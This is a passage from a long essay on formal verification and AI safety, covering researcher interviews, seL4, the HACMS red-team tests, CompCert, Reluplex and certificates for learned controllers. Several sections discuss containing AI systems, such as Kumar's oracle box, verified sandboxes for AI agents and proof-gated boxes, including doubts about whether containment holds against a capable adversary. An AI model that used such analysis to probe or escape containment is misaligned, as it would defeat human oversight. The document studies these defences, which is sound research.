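Platzer gave the most concrete account of how this distrust arises. In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he recalled that as a new PhD student he was designing a logic for cyber-physical systems, mainly out of curiosity about the theory, when someone showed him a model of the European Train Control System. Its designers had chosen critical values, such as the point at which a train starts to brake, more or less at random, based on how they performed in a few simulations. When the speed rose a little, the trains in the model collided.

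A few simulations could miss this because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A train that slows by half a metre per second every second needs 2,500 metres to stop from 50 metres per second, but 3,025 metres from 55. If it starts to brake 2,500 metres before an obstacle, it stops just in time from 50 metres per second but hits the obstacle from 55. A proof would give the safe braking point as a formula that covers every speed.

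Years later, Platzer's own group was surprised when a robot controller it had verified would not enter narrow doorways. The postdocs who tried it out thought it was too cautious, but the model let obstacles move freely, so the controller had to allow for one coming round a corner before the robot could see it. An unverified controller built elsewhere had treated walls as fixed and sometimes crashed. Its developers confirmed that partly hidden obstacles had caused trouble in practice.

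Platzer said that verification reduces the question of whether a physical system is correct to whether its makers got the model right, and that a proof can be true and still not apply to reality. This limits how far the engineering analogy extends to AI, because AI's effects on people are much harder to model than a train's motion.

In *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Pierce, who was working on a secure computer for DARPA, rated a well-engineered but unverified operating system 1 out of 10 for security and a fully verified one 8. He withheld the last two points because every proof rests on assumptions, such as working hardware, that an attacker with a hair dryer and access to the processor could break. Muehlhauser raised a sceptic's objection that many security failures come from dangers nobody thought to put in the requirements. Pierce agreed that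 verification does not remove these, but he would still bet on the verified system because writing a specification forces someone to think carefully about at least some of what the system should do.

That argument applies to AI better than the others, since people can learn something even from a failed attempt to specify safe behaviour, though this is a much weaker benefit than a guarantee.

### Catastrophe as a reason, and as an argument

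Koen Holtman, an independent alignment researcher, defended using formal methods for AI safety in a forum debate in December 2021. His opponent, another alignment researcher who knew the field, had said that companies pay for formal methods only when lives are at stake, as with aircraft. Holtman replied that advanced AI could kill far more people than any plane crash, so a useful safety proof that took two person-years would be worth the money.

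Holtman's account of why he started is less dramatic. He had worked on formal methods at Eindhoven University in the 1990s and considered an academic career in the field, but decided against it because academics seemed to have too little interest in going beyond toy problems, and industry too little interest in the results. After years in internet engineering and industrial research, he had enough money to work on whatever he liked and to write papers without page limits. He looked through various "fun" open problems and judged that those in advanced AI safety were especially suited to formal methods. He cited catastrophe to argue that others should pay for proofs, but tractability and enjoyment explain at least as much of his own choice. Institutional profiles probably understate fun as a motive, since they rarely mention it.

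Holtman followed an older tradition, associated with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in which a designer develops a program and its proof together, often with pen and paper. He was not proposing to run a theorem prover on finished AI systems. He wanted to start with single safety properties, such as an agent's willingness to let people correct it, not with the whole of human morality.

His opponent answered that useful safety properties were themselves extremely hard to specify. Algorithms that coordinate several computers are often shorter than a student's second or third programming project, yet they are very hard to prove correct. The opponent therefore thought success with them gave little reason to expect success with the most complex program ever written, and added that competing companies would not accept a two-year delay. Holtman replied that researchers should do the two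 years of work in advance, and that most learning algorithms fit into a few lines of pseudocode.

That last reply is only partly convincing, because those lines describe how a network learns, not what it does afterwards. Holtman gave a better answer by proving properties that hold whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. The difficulty is then with the world model. The proof applies to a real system only if the system has the structure the proof assumes, such as a separate utility function that its designers can edit, and trained networks may have no such structure.

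Rohin Shah said he was interested in better ways to specify good behaviour, which is an interest in a problem more than in a danger. He wrote that "many people" believed researchers would ultimately need to prove theorems about the safety of AI.

### Money, new users and cheaper proofs

Few researchers give money as a reason for moving, but some have talked openly about how their field gets it. Constable told Muehlhauser that part of his job was making predictions five to seven years ahead and trying to attract funding for a feasible goal. He expected proof to remain too expensive for wide use in industry for at least ten years. Kathleen Fisher said companies tend to underinvest in security because it only ensures that something works as it is supposed to, so they treat it as a cost. Researchers who need funding and face weak demand have good reason to welcome people who think a software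 failure could be disastrous.

Some of the contact with AI safety also suited work already under way. In *Crowd-sourcing Software Verification*, Galois advertised an engineer's interview with MIRI as news about a DARPA project. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* describes a grant to Platzer that built on a tool his group had already used to analyse an aircraft collision-avoidance system. That analysis had taken considerable effort, and he hoped more people would adopt the technology if it took less effort to use.

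In the same interviews, Klein thought that generating code and its proof together from a specification could make high-assurance systems "dramatically cheaper", and Constable predicted that machine learning would guide the search for proofs while conventional tools checked the results. Arquint now works roughly this way. He reports large productivity gains from giving AI systems access to verification tools, whose error messages let people and machines correct a proof step by step. However, the AI agent he used failed several times on a piece of cryptographic code.

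In *The Great Security Update*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kathleen Fisher and Byron Cook said that proofs were becoming both easier to produce and more urgently needed. Fisher was about to become head of ARIA, a British government research funder, and Cook leads work on automated reasoning at Amazon. They were invited as experts by a host who already thought formal methods were important. Fisher said that AI was helping attackers of every kind, from beginners to hostile states. Cook was more optimistic. He said that after an attack, engineers can write down the property that would have ruled it out and check their code against it, and that generative AI is very good at helping to find the proofs.

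Neither Fisher nor Cook promised complete security. Fisher compared today's software to a house with its doors and windows open, and said the immediate task was to close and lock them. Cook pointed out that a proof about a program usually depends on the processor being correct, and that a proof about the processor would still depend on assumptions about physics.

Their threat model is mostly that of computer security. Fisher listed an AI agent that might "run amok" alongside ransomware gangs and hostile governments. She had been pursuing the same aim for years. In *Professor Kathleen Fisher* (Iskander, 2018), she recalled going to DARPA with the idea of applying the mathematics behind seL4 and a verified C compiler to operating-system software. She is therefore a borderline case of a mover, because her methods and purpose have stayed much the same while AI has added to the threats she defends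 against.

### The career-advice debate, and those who declined

In 2020, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, listed formal verification as a promising career idea. The charity later reviewed the path and rated it "Sometimes recommended — under-researched", based on interviews with several people and at least half a day's reading. Its main argument for the path is that proof assistants might eventually help generate programs that solve parts of the alignment problem, if someone can specify those parts correctly. It also directs readers to critics of the idea.

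Quinn Dougherty, one of those critics, published a long analysis in 2021 of whether an expert in verification tools could make a difference to existential safety. He had held a security-related programming job, studied standard textbooks on proof assistants and written small mathematical libraries in Coq. He said he enjoyed the work, but he put the probability of "no" at between two thirds and three quarters.

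Dougherty thought researchers might one day define safe AI mathematically and find a practical way to implement the definition, define it but find no practical way to implement it, or never manage to define it. Verification tools are most useful in the first case. He also thought harm might build up from the ordinary behaviour of many slightly misaligned systems, and that removing programming errors would not prevent this. He doubted that companies would adopt a verified method even if one existed, citing Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had admitted in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problems formal methods were meant to solve.

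By 2025 Dougherty was promoting formal methods for AI security, although he still saw little hope of proving a trained network safe. He wanted proofs about the software around AI systems instead, such as remote login tools, as one layer of defence among several. He also proposed a box in which an AI could act only by submitting code with a proof that the code met a specification written by people. He was betting that AI would become far better than people at finding proofs before it became able to cause the worst disasters. He told formal-methods researchers that AI security specialists were a vital source of users for their tools.

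His later argument combines security, falling costs and new users, but leaves most of his earlier objection unanswered. His account of changing his mind is easier to trust than most because he wrote down his doubts at the time. Holtman was looking back over about thirty years, and people who do that tend to describe their careers as having had a clearer direction than they did.

Others considered the same arguments and stayed sceptical. One person who replied to Dougherty had used machine learning for formal verification, with security in mind, before moving to alignment. They thought most altruistic people who would be good at verification would be nearly as good at alignment research, and would do more good by working on it directly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Dougherty cited, was more interested in working out what a component of an AI system should guarantee than in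 finding better ways to prove that it did.

Another commenter, who worked at the intersection of the two subjects, agreed with Dougherty's pessimism but still sketched a plan. People would define alignment formally so that it covered an agent's successors too, build a first generation of very simple agents, and prove them aligned. Each generation would have to prove the next one aligned, and people would check the proofs with ordinary software. The commenter warned that any of these steps might be extremely hard, and that a strict definition might prevent the agents from building anything new. The plan raises a problem similar to the one behind Ramana Kumar's 2015 grant, which was how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does.

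In February 2022 the commenter clarified that formal verification did not look like a promising career path, that the plan was not very practical, and that they were "not at all sold on AI safety". A search for people who have written about using formal methods for alignment would still include this commenter.

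## What verified software achieved in use

Gerwin Klein and Kathleen Fisher, two of the researchers Muehlhauser interviewed, led projects that people cite when they argue that proof can make AI safer. Klein's team verified the seL4 kernel, and Fisher's programme at DARPA put it and other verified software into vehicles for professional hackers to attack. The verified parts held up well there and in two studies that searched other verified software for bugs. Most of the faults that testers found were in specifications, in the proofs' assumptions, or in unverified code next to the verified parts.

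### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part small by moving device drivers and most other services outside it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that a microkernel written in 8,700 lines of C behaves only in ways its specification allows, a property called functional correctness.

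The team proved this by refinement, which compares the program with its specification one step at a time. If the program can move from state s to state s′, and s corresponds to a state σ of the specification, then the specification must allow a move from σ to some σ′ that corresponds to s′. For example, a specification might treat the threads waiting to run as a list, while the C code stores them as records with pointers in both directions. When the code removes a thread from the middle, it has to change a pointer in each neighbour. The proof must show that the pointers still describe the right list afterwards, and that nothing else in the kernel damages them. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation preserves.

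The proof covers any behavior by programs running on the kernel, whether buggy or malicious. If the proof's assumptions hold, no request from a program can crash the kernel, trap it in an infinite loop or overflow one of its buffers.

The Isabelle proof was 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of C. Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into work specific to seL4. Student projects and work on moving the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips. In one place, the code checked for a null value when the interrupt controller used 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active. Klein and colleagues wrote that many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or created security holes.

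The 2009 proof stopped at the C source code. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, cache management and 600 lines of assembly code were correct, and it left out about 1,200 lines of boot code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the team's later proof that the binary code matches the C, which means users no longer have to trust the compiler. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules.

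In the 2009 paper, Klein and colleagues conceded that their proof did not close the gap between the specification and the world, but pointed out that the specification was a third the size of the C code and used simpler concepts, which made it easier to reason about. They estimated that building and verifying a second kernel of this kind would take eight person-years, twice what a standard cost model predicted for the same code with no assurance.

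Later changes can also take a lot of work. After the team added a simple system call, updating the proof took less than a week. But another new feature, which changed less than 5 percent of the code, broke many invariants, and re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year.

### Hacking the HACMS vehicles

Fisher's programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), tested whether such proofs would help against real attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers developed their methods on open vehicles, then applied them to restricted ones. The air team started with an open-source quadcopter and moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Other teams worked on ground vehicles.

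The red team of attackers had the source code and all the design documents, but no physical access to the vehicles. The programme assumed the hardware was correct. The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it stop responding to its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the controls.

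The air team then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, partly in a language designed to produce C code without memory errors. The new system had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The researchers proved that it had no memory errors, that it dropped any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that it eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. An attacker could still block all messages by jamming the radio. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break in wirelessly and failed.

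For the next, harder test, the quadcopter's mission computer now ran seL4, which divided it into two partitions, one with the verified code for security and communication and the other with Linux and an unverified vision application. The red team received administrator access to the Linux side, so it could run any code there. After six weeks it had not escaped from the partition or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter in mid-air and destroyed the vision application, but every function needed for flight kept working.

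Fisher had led the programme, so the red team's account is a useful check. Draper Laboratory, an engineering non-profit, ran the team with a penetration-testing company and Oxford University. Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017) credits the final vehicles with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but reports that vulnerabilities remained.

Some of the weaknesses were in the specifications. An air vehicle violated its geofence, the software boundary meant to keep it inside a set area. The red team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Platzer encountered the same kind of mistake in the train model. Other weaknesses were in communications, many aspects of which DARPA had ruled out of scope early on. Draper Laboratory found that non-experts misunderstood what the tools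 guaranteed, and so believed their systems were safer than they were.

These tests are strong evidence that the combined changes worked, but they don't show how much proof contributed. The researchers also added authentication, changed the quadcopter's processor and replaced its software architecture. Nobody gave the red team an unverified vehicle with the same new design, so some of the improvement may have come from better engineering.

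### Looking for bugs in verified software

A study of C compilers came closer to a controlled comparison. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version produced a different output from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. For example, one released version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a short function that compares 1 with 255, so the function reported 1 as the larger number.

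Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested, including the verified compiler CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. But CompCert's bugs were in parts that its proof did not cover. Fisher and colleagues explain that some were in the front end, which reads the source program and had no proof at the time, and others were in the mathematical model of the hardware. CompCert's developers later fixed and verified the front end.

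Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle stage of CompCert, which rearranges code to make it faster, though they found bugs in that stage of every other compiler they tested. Their verdict, quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), applied to the version still under development in early 2011. The researchers spent about six years of processor time trying to make that version produce wrong code with Csmith, and could not.

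Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result does not cover those features. CompCert also optimises less than its rivals, which leaves fewer places for bugs. The code it produced ran 12 percent slower than GCC's at a common optimisation setting. Even so, the study is good evidence that the proof removed a class of bugs that testing had left in the other compilers.

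CompCert took three person-years, far less than seL4. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. A compiler divides naturally into separate passes, which researchers can verify one at a time. Its correctness is also easy to state briefly (the translated program must behave as the original does), while a kernel's is not.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must coordinate through messages. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results.

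When members of a system-safety mailing list discussed the study, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted a passage that reflects better on verification. The bugs the study found were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols themselves and found none, in sharp contrast with the known bugs in unverified systems.

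Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a specification may guarantee too little, for example by not requiring a system to carry out each request at most once. If a customer's computer receives no reply to a payment request and sends it again, a server proved correct against that specification may act on both copies and charge the customer twice.

Given where these bugs occur, a team with a proof can spend its remaining time reviewing the specification and testing the connecting code instead of rechecking the protocol. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) argues that this leaves much less code to audit, although auditors can still make serious mistakes. Attackers can use the same pattern to start with the edges of the verified part. A proof is therefore most useful when the verified part is large and difficult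 and its edges are small and simple.

On the same mailing list, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that verified software should be compared with software that developers had checked by other techniques. He wanted to know which technique gives the most reliable software for a fixed budget, which none of these studies shows. The seL4 estimate of twice the usual cost comes from the people who did the proof, and it doesn't include a comparison of failures.

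### Demonstrations and deployment

HACMS tested prototypes for weeks at a time, and Csmith tested compilers on randomly generated programs unlike those people write. Good deployment evidence would instead come from records of how often verified systems and similar unverified ones failed over years of ordinary use.

By 2017, industry was adopting seL4, CompCert was on sale, and work was under way to qualify CompCert for aviation, according to Fisher and colleagues. They classed the other six verified systems in their comparison as research prototypes.

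Their clearest examples of routine use involve lighter methods. Facebook ran a tool called Infer on each code change, usually in under ten minutes, and developers had to deal with any problem it found before submitting the change. To run this fast, Infer ruled out only a few kinds of error, such as using null pointers. At Amazon, an engineer persuaded colleagues to try model checking by calling it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and not mentioning formal methods.

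According to Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the success of HACMS led to a clause in an American defence act that directed the Department of Defense to study the programme's tools, and the British funder ARIA later used HACMS as a precedent. This shows that governments found the demonstrations convincing, but it provides little evidence of how the software performs in service.

### Kumar's verified computer

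Ramana Kumar's 2019 slides presented two results from the previous year: a box that rewards an oracle AI only for answers nobody sees, and a computer on which proofs link each layer to the next, from a program's specification down to the design of the processor that runs it. His worked example for the computer was a sorting program.

| Layer | In the example | Link to the next layer |
|---|---|---|
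| Formal specification | The output is the input words in order | A person writes the next layer and proves that it meets this one |
| Executable specification | A sorting function written in logic | A tool generates the program together with a proof |
| CakeML source code | The sorting program | A verified compiler translates it |
| Machine code | Instructions for a processor called Silver | A proof shows that the processor design carries them out |
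| Processor design | A circuit described in the language Verilog | The chip maker's tools, without a proof |
| Physical circuit | A programmable chip on a board | None |

The proofs combine into a single theorem that the original specification allows everything the processor does when it runs the machine code. As a larger demonstration, the CakeML compiler ran on Silver. Users no longer have to trust the programmer, the compiler, the program that loads the code or the processor design. They still have to trust the chip maker's tools, the external memory, the board and the formal requirements. Kumar added that this was "very far from typical software development".

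The proof for the oracle box ended at a higher level, the machine code for ordinary x86 processors, so it assumed that the computer loaded the code correctly and that the mathematical model of the processor was accurate.

Kumar's specification of the box also contains a small example of what a proof can miss. The box draws one of 256 characters. The specification prints the answer if the character is among the lower 128 and erases it otherwise, but a comment labels the lower 128 as the case for erasing. The mistake is harmless while both cases are equally likely. But if someone trusted the comment and lowered the threshold from 128 to 26 to make erasure rare, the box would erase about 90 percent of answers instead of 10 percent. The proof would still be valid, because comments are not part of the specification.

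The specification treats the AI's answer as text that arrives from outside. It covers what the box prints and what reward it gives, but not other ways the AI might affect the world. Kumar listed protection against those as a separate requirement. He saw containment as useful for experiments and as a fallback, but not as a complete solution. Researchers disagree about whether it could hold a capable adversary.

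### What carries over to AI

The HACMS test with administrator access is the closest match to an AI agent working in a sandbox, a restricted area of a computer. The agent would take the place of the Linux partition, and a verified kernel would limit what it could reach. Engineers would not need to describe how the agent behaves, because the seL4 proof already allows for programs that run any code at all. A learned system is therefore no harder to isolate in this way than a malicious program that a person wrote.

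The same methods could protect the interfaces around a model, such as the code that checks whether a message is well formed. They could also harden the infrastructure an AI system might attack. Fisher and colleagues list verified file systems, cryptographic code and a web browser, though with limited features. A company that often changed this software would have to keep paying to update the proofs.

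Isolation cannot ensure that what a program sends through its permitted channels is safe. The vision application on the quadcopter had no permitted way to disrupt the flight, so the kernel could block any attempt. But a coding assistant has to deliver code to its user, and a verified kernel will pass that code on whether or not it is harmful.

Verifying the model itself is harder still. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because researchers then have to work out what it was meant to do. They recommend developing the code and its proof together, as the seL4 team did when it rearranged parts of the kernel to make them easier to verify. Nobody can do that with a trained network, because no programmer writes its weights. Kumar limited his claim of feasibility to "complex but well-specified computer systems" and left open how to verify learned systems and what to do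 when no formal specification exists.

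## Experiments and theory on learned systems

A neural network gets its weights from training rather than from a programmer. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and the network is a mathematical function, so researchers can try to prove things about it as they would about a program. They have succeeded with collision-avoidance networks for drones, controllers for simple simulated machines, and a tiny transformer that picks the largest of four numbers. All of these networks were far smaller than the ones behind chatbots, and in each case someone could specify the correct behaviour.

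### Interval bounds and case splitting

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. Take a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, whose output is

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 1.5 limit. Interval arithmetic takes the worst case of each ReLU separately, but the two ReLUs can never both give 1 because one difference is always the negative of the other.

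Case splitting finds the exact maximum by treating each combination of active and inactive ReLUs separately. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. In each case the network is a linear formula, which standard solvers can maximise. If only the first ReLU is active, the output is x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, the output is x2 − x1, also at most 1. They cannot both be active at once, and if neither is, the output is 0. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the engineer's claim holds. But two ReLUs give four cases, and n ReLUs can need 2^n, which is about 2 × 10^90 for a network with 300 ReLUs.

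Later tools work between these extremes. One technique bounds each ReLU by straight lines. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so the toy network's output is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, leaving a bound of 1 without case splitting. Another technique divides the input region. If a tool cuts each input's range in half, interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1 on each of the four resulting squares.

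Straight-line bounds are rarely exact on larger networks, so many tools start with them and split into cases only where the result is too loose. This combination is called branch and bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes it as both efficient and complete, although a complete tool may take a very long time to settle a question.

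### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Until 2017, tools for proving properties of neural networks could handle only very small ones, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) raised the limit to several hundred nodes. Clark Barrett later co-wrote the 2024 paper that introduced the guaranteed safe AI approach.

Their test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers had started with a table of more than 2 gigabytes that listed the best advice for each situation. To save memory, they trained 45 networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds). It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.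 Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out bad advice in situations between the tested ones.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then fixes these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into active and inactive cases only after fixing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other variables, which can settle whether other ReLUs are active. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often left no others to decide.

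Reluplex and five other solvers were given eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. The commercial solver Gurobi answered three. Of the four general-purpose SMT solvers, two answered two questions each and the others answered none.

The researchers then checked ten more demanding properties. Six held on every network they tested. For example, one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A seventh held on 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing in total to verify, but the check timed out on four others. The check of an eighth timed out on the only network they tried.

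Reluplex showed that the ninth property failed by finding a situation in which a network's advice conflicted with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The tenth property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached an answer. People later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the other aircraft is distant. The fault was in the property, not the networks. Reluplex could not detect such a fault by itself, but its counterexamples showed people where to look for one.

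Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee that its proofs were sound. They planned to have later versions produce proofs that a separate program could check. Work on such proofs has continued, and the January 2026 programme of the verification conference VMCAI lists a talk by Omri Isac, Barrett, Katz and others on minimising the proofs that network verifiers produce.

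### Larger networks and transformers

The size of the largest verified network is a poor measure of progress, because the difficulty also depends on the property being verified. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness, which means that a network's advice stays the same when its input moves slightly away from a chosen point. For one point, they proved in 6 seconds that changes of up to 0.01 in each input would not alter the advice, but the proof for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. When the inputs can change only slightly, few ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, so the solver has few cases to check.

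A tool can therefore verify a much larger network if the property concerns only tiny changes to one picture. A property of all inputs is much harder to verify. To prove that a small change to any input has only a small effect on the output, Katz and colleagues had to analyze two copies of the network together, which doubled the number of ReLUs, and they could no longer restrict the inputs to a small region. They managed this only for small networks.

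By 2025, researchers had common file formats for networks and properties, and an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 benchmarks in that year's round. Some researchers have since turned to the hardware methods of the largest AI companies. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies two techniques that engineers developed to spread the training of large models across many processors. More processors help with the size of a network but much less with the number of cases, which can double with every additional ReLU.

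*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* calls the verification of transformers "underexplored" and harder than that of older networks, partly because their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Bounding each factor separately can give a loose bound on the product. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x(1 − x) by 1, because each factor can be as large as 1. The true maximum is 0.25, since one factor shrinks as the other grows. A transformer contains many such products, and each layer passes its loose bounds on to the next.

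Language models also have too many possible inputs to test one by one. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), any sound verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try all of them in the worst case. The paper argues that a practical verifier needs a set of inputs with a compact symbolic description, such as all strings that match a pattern. That could suit a model that reads dates or account numbers, but not one that accepts any question.

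The same paper argues against training a model so that its output can never change faster than some fixed rate. Such a limit would make proofs easier, but the paper argues that it interferes with the selective attention that makes transformers useful and reduces accuracy too much to justify the weak guarantees it provides.

Quinn Dougherty, the former critic who now promotes formal methods for AI security, thinks researchers who use SMT solvers have made decent progress on the kinds of networks used in computer vision but have not put nearly enough effort into adapting their techniques to transformers.

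### Certificates for learned controllers

Proofs about ACAS Xu's advice do not show that the aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. Researchers in cyber-physical systems use certificates to prove properties of a controller and its surroundings together. Checking a certificate is easier than finding one, so some of these researchers now train neural networks to find certificates.

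In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), Abate, Ahmed and colleagues looked for Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system is stable. A Lyapunov function is zero at the system's resting point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every path, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If such a function exists, the system settles towards its resting point.

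Their program first trains a small network to act as V on a random sample of points. An SMT solver then searches the whole region for a point where V fails one of the conditions. If the solver finds one, the program adds it and 20 random points near it to the sample, and trains the network again. If the solver reports that there are no counterexamples, V is a valid certificate, even though the program found it by trial and error, because the solver has checked the conditions at every point in the region.

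One of Abate and colleagues' test systems moves according to dx/dt = −x + xy and dy/dt = −y. A natural first guess, V = x² + y², falls at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but rises at a rate of 192 at (10, 2). Training on that point would push the learner to give y more weight. The function x² + 2,500y² is positive and falling at every point within 100 of the origin, except the origin. Their program certified the same region after three rounds and two counterexamples, using a network with only two hidden neurons.

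The researchers tested the method on four systems with two or three variables. It certified regions with radii from 100 to 1,000, taking at most 34 seconds per system. Two similar methods worked within a radius of 1 but timed out on larger regions. SOSTOOLS, a numerical tool, covered a wider region than the new method on one system and a narrower one on another. On the other two, its answers took too long to check.

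The loop may never end because the solver can keep finding counterexamples, and larger networks did not solve this. At a radius of 200, every network with two hidden layers timed out, while one with a single layer of five neurons succeeded in 23 seconds. Abate and colleagues also warned that the verifier's performance is sensitive to the number of variables in the system.

Real machines face random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that can sometimes make a certificate's value rise. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a kind of certificate whose value only has to fall on average.

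Suppose that at each step, a machine's error x is multiplied by either 0.5 or 1.2, with equal chance, and an error of 1 or more in either direction is unsafe. Take V = x². Its average value after one step is

(0.25x² + 1.44x²)/2 = 0.845x²

A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. By a standard theorem, the chance that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches a level L is at most its starting value divided by L. If the machine starts at x = 0.2, V starts at 0.04. The machine is unsafe when V reaches 1, so the chance that it ever becomes unsafe is at most 4 percent.

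If the engineers measured badly and the larger factor is really 1.4, the average value of V after one step would be (0.25 + 1.96)/2 = 1.105 times its old value, so V would no longer be a certificate. The 4 percent claim would also be false. Five consecutive growth steps take x from 0.2 to about 1.08, and the chance of that is 1 in 32, or about 3.1 percent. Eight-step paths with one halving, somewhere in the first five steps, add about 2 percent, which already brings the total above 5 percent.

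A weaker certificate still works with a factor of 1.4, because |x| falls on average to 0.95 of its old value. The chance of ever becoming unsafe is then at most 20 percent. This bound holds for either factor, so an engineer who is unsure of the measurements, and cannot determine the right factor from the mathematics, may prefer it to the tighter one.

Žikelić and colleagues' certificates also guarantee that the machine reaches a target. Their program trains two networks together, a controller and a certificate, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. To check that the certificate's value falls on average everywhere, the verifier calculates how fast the functions can change between neighbouring points on a grid, then tests a slightly stricter condition at each point to cover the gaps. This works well in low dimensions, but a grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two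 dimensions and 10^20 in ten.

Žikelić and colleagues ran the program on three simulated tasks with a limit of three hours. They proved that the controller reached its target safely with a probability of at least 93.3 percent on a two-dimensional system, 92.1 percent on a pendulum that must balance upright, and 90.4 percent on a task with two obstacles. An older kind of certificate, which they adapted for comparison, gave guarantees of 83.4 percent on the first task and 47.9 percent on the second, but none on the third.

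In a second experiment, they started from poorly trained controllers. When they kept the controller fixed and trained only the certificate, the program failed on all three tasks. When the program could also change the controller, it obtained guarantees of 96.7 percent on the two-dimensional system and 80.9 percent on the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. This partly answers the objection that nobody can design a trained network to suit its proof, the way the seL4 team designed its kernel. No person chose the weights, but on two of the tasks training adjusted them until a proof succeeded.

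Longer tasks are harder to certify. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that had to cross a square floor divided into nine rooms without touching the walls. When they trained one controller for the whole journey, the agent sometimes hit a wall, and they could prove nothing about the controller. They then divided the journey into short trips between rooms and trained a controller and a certificate for each.

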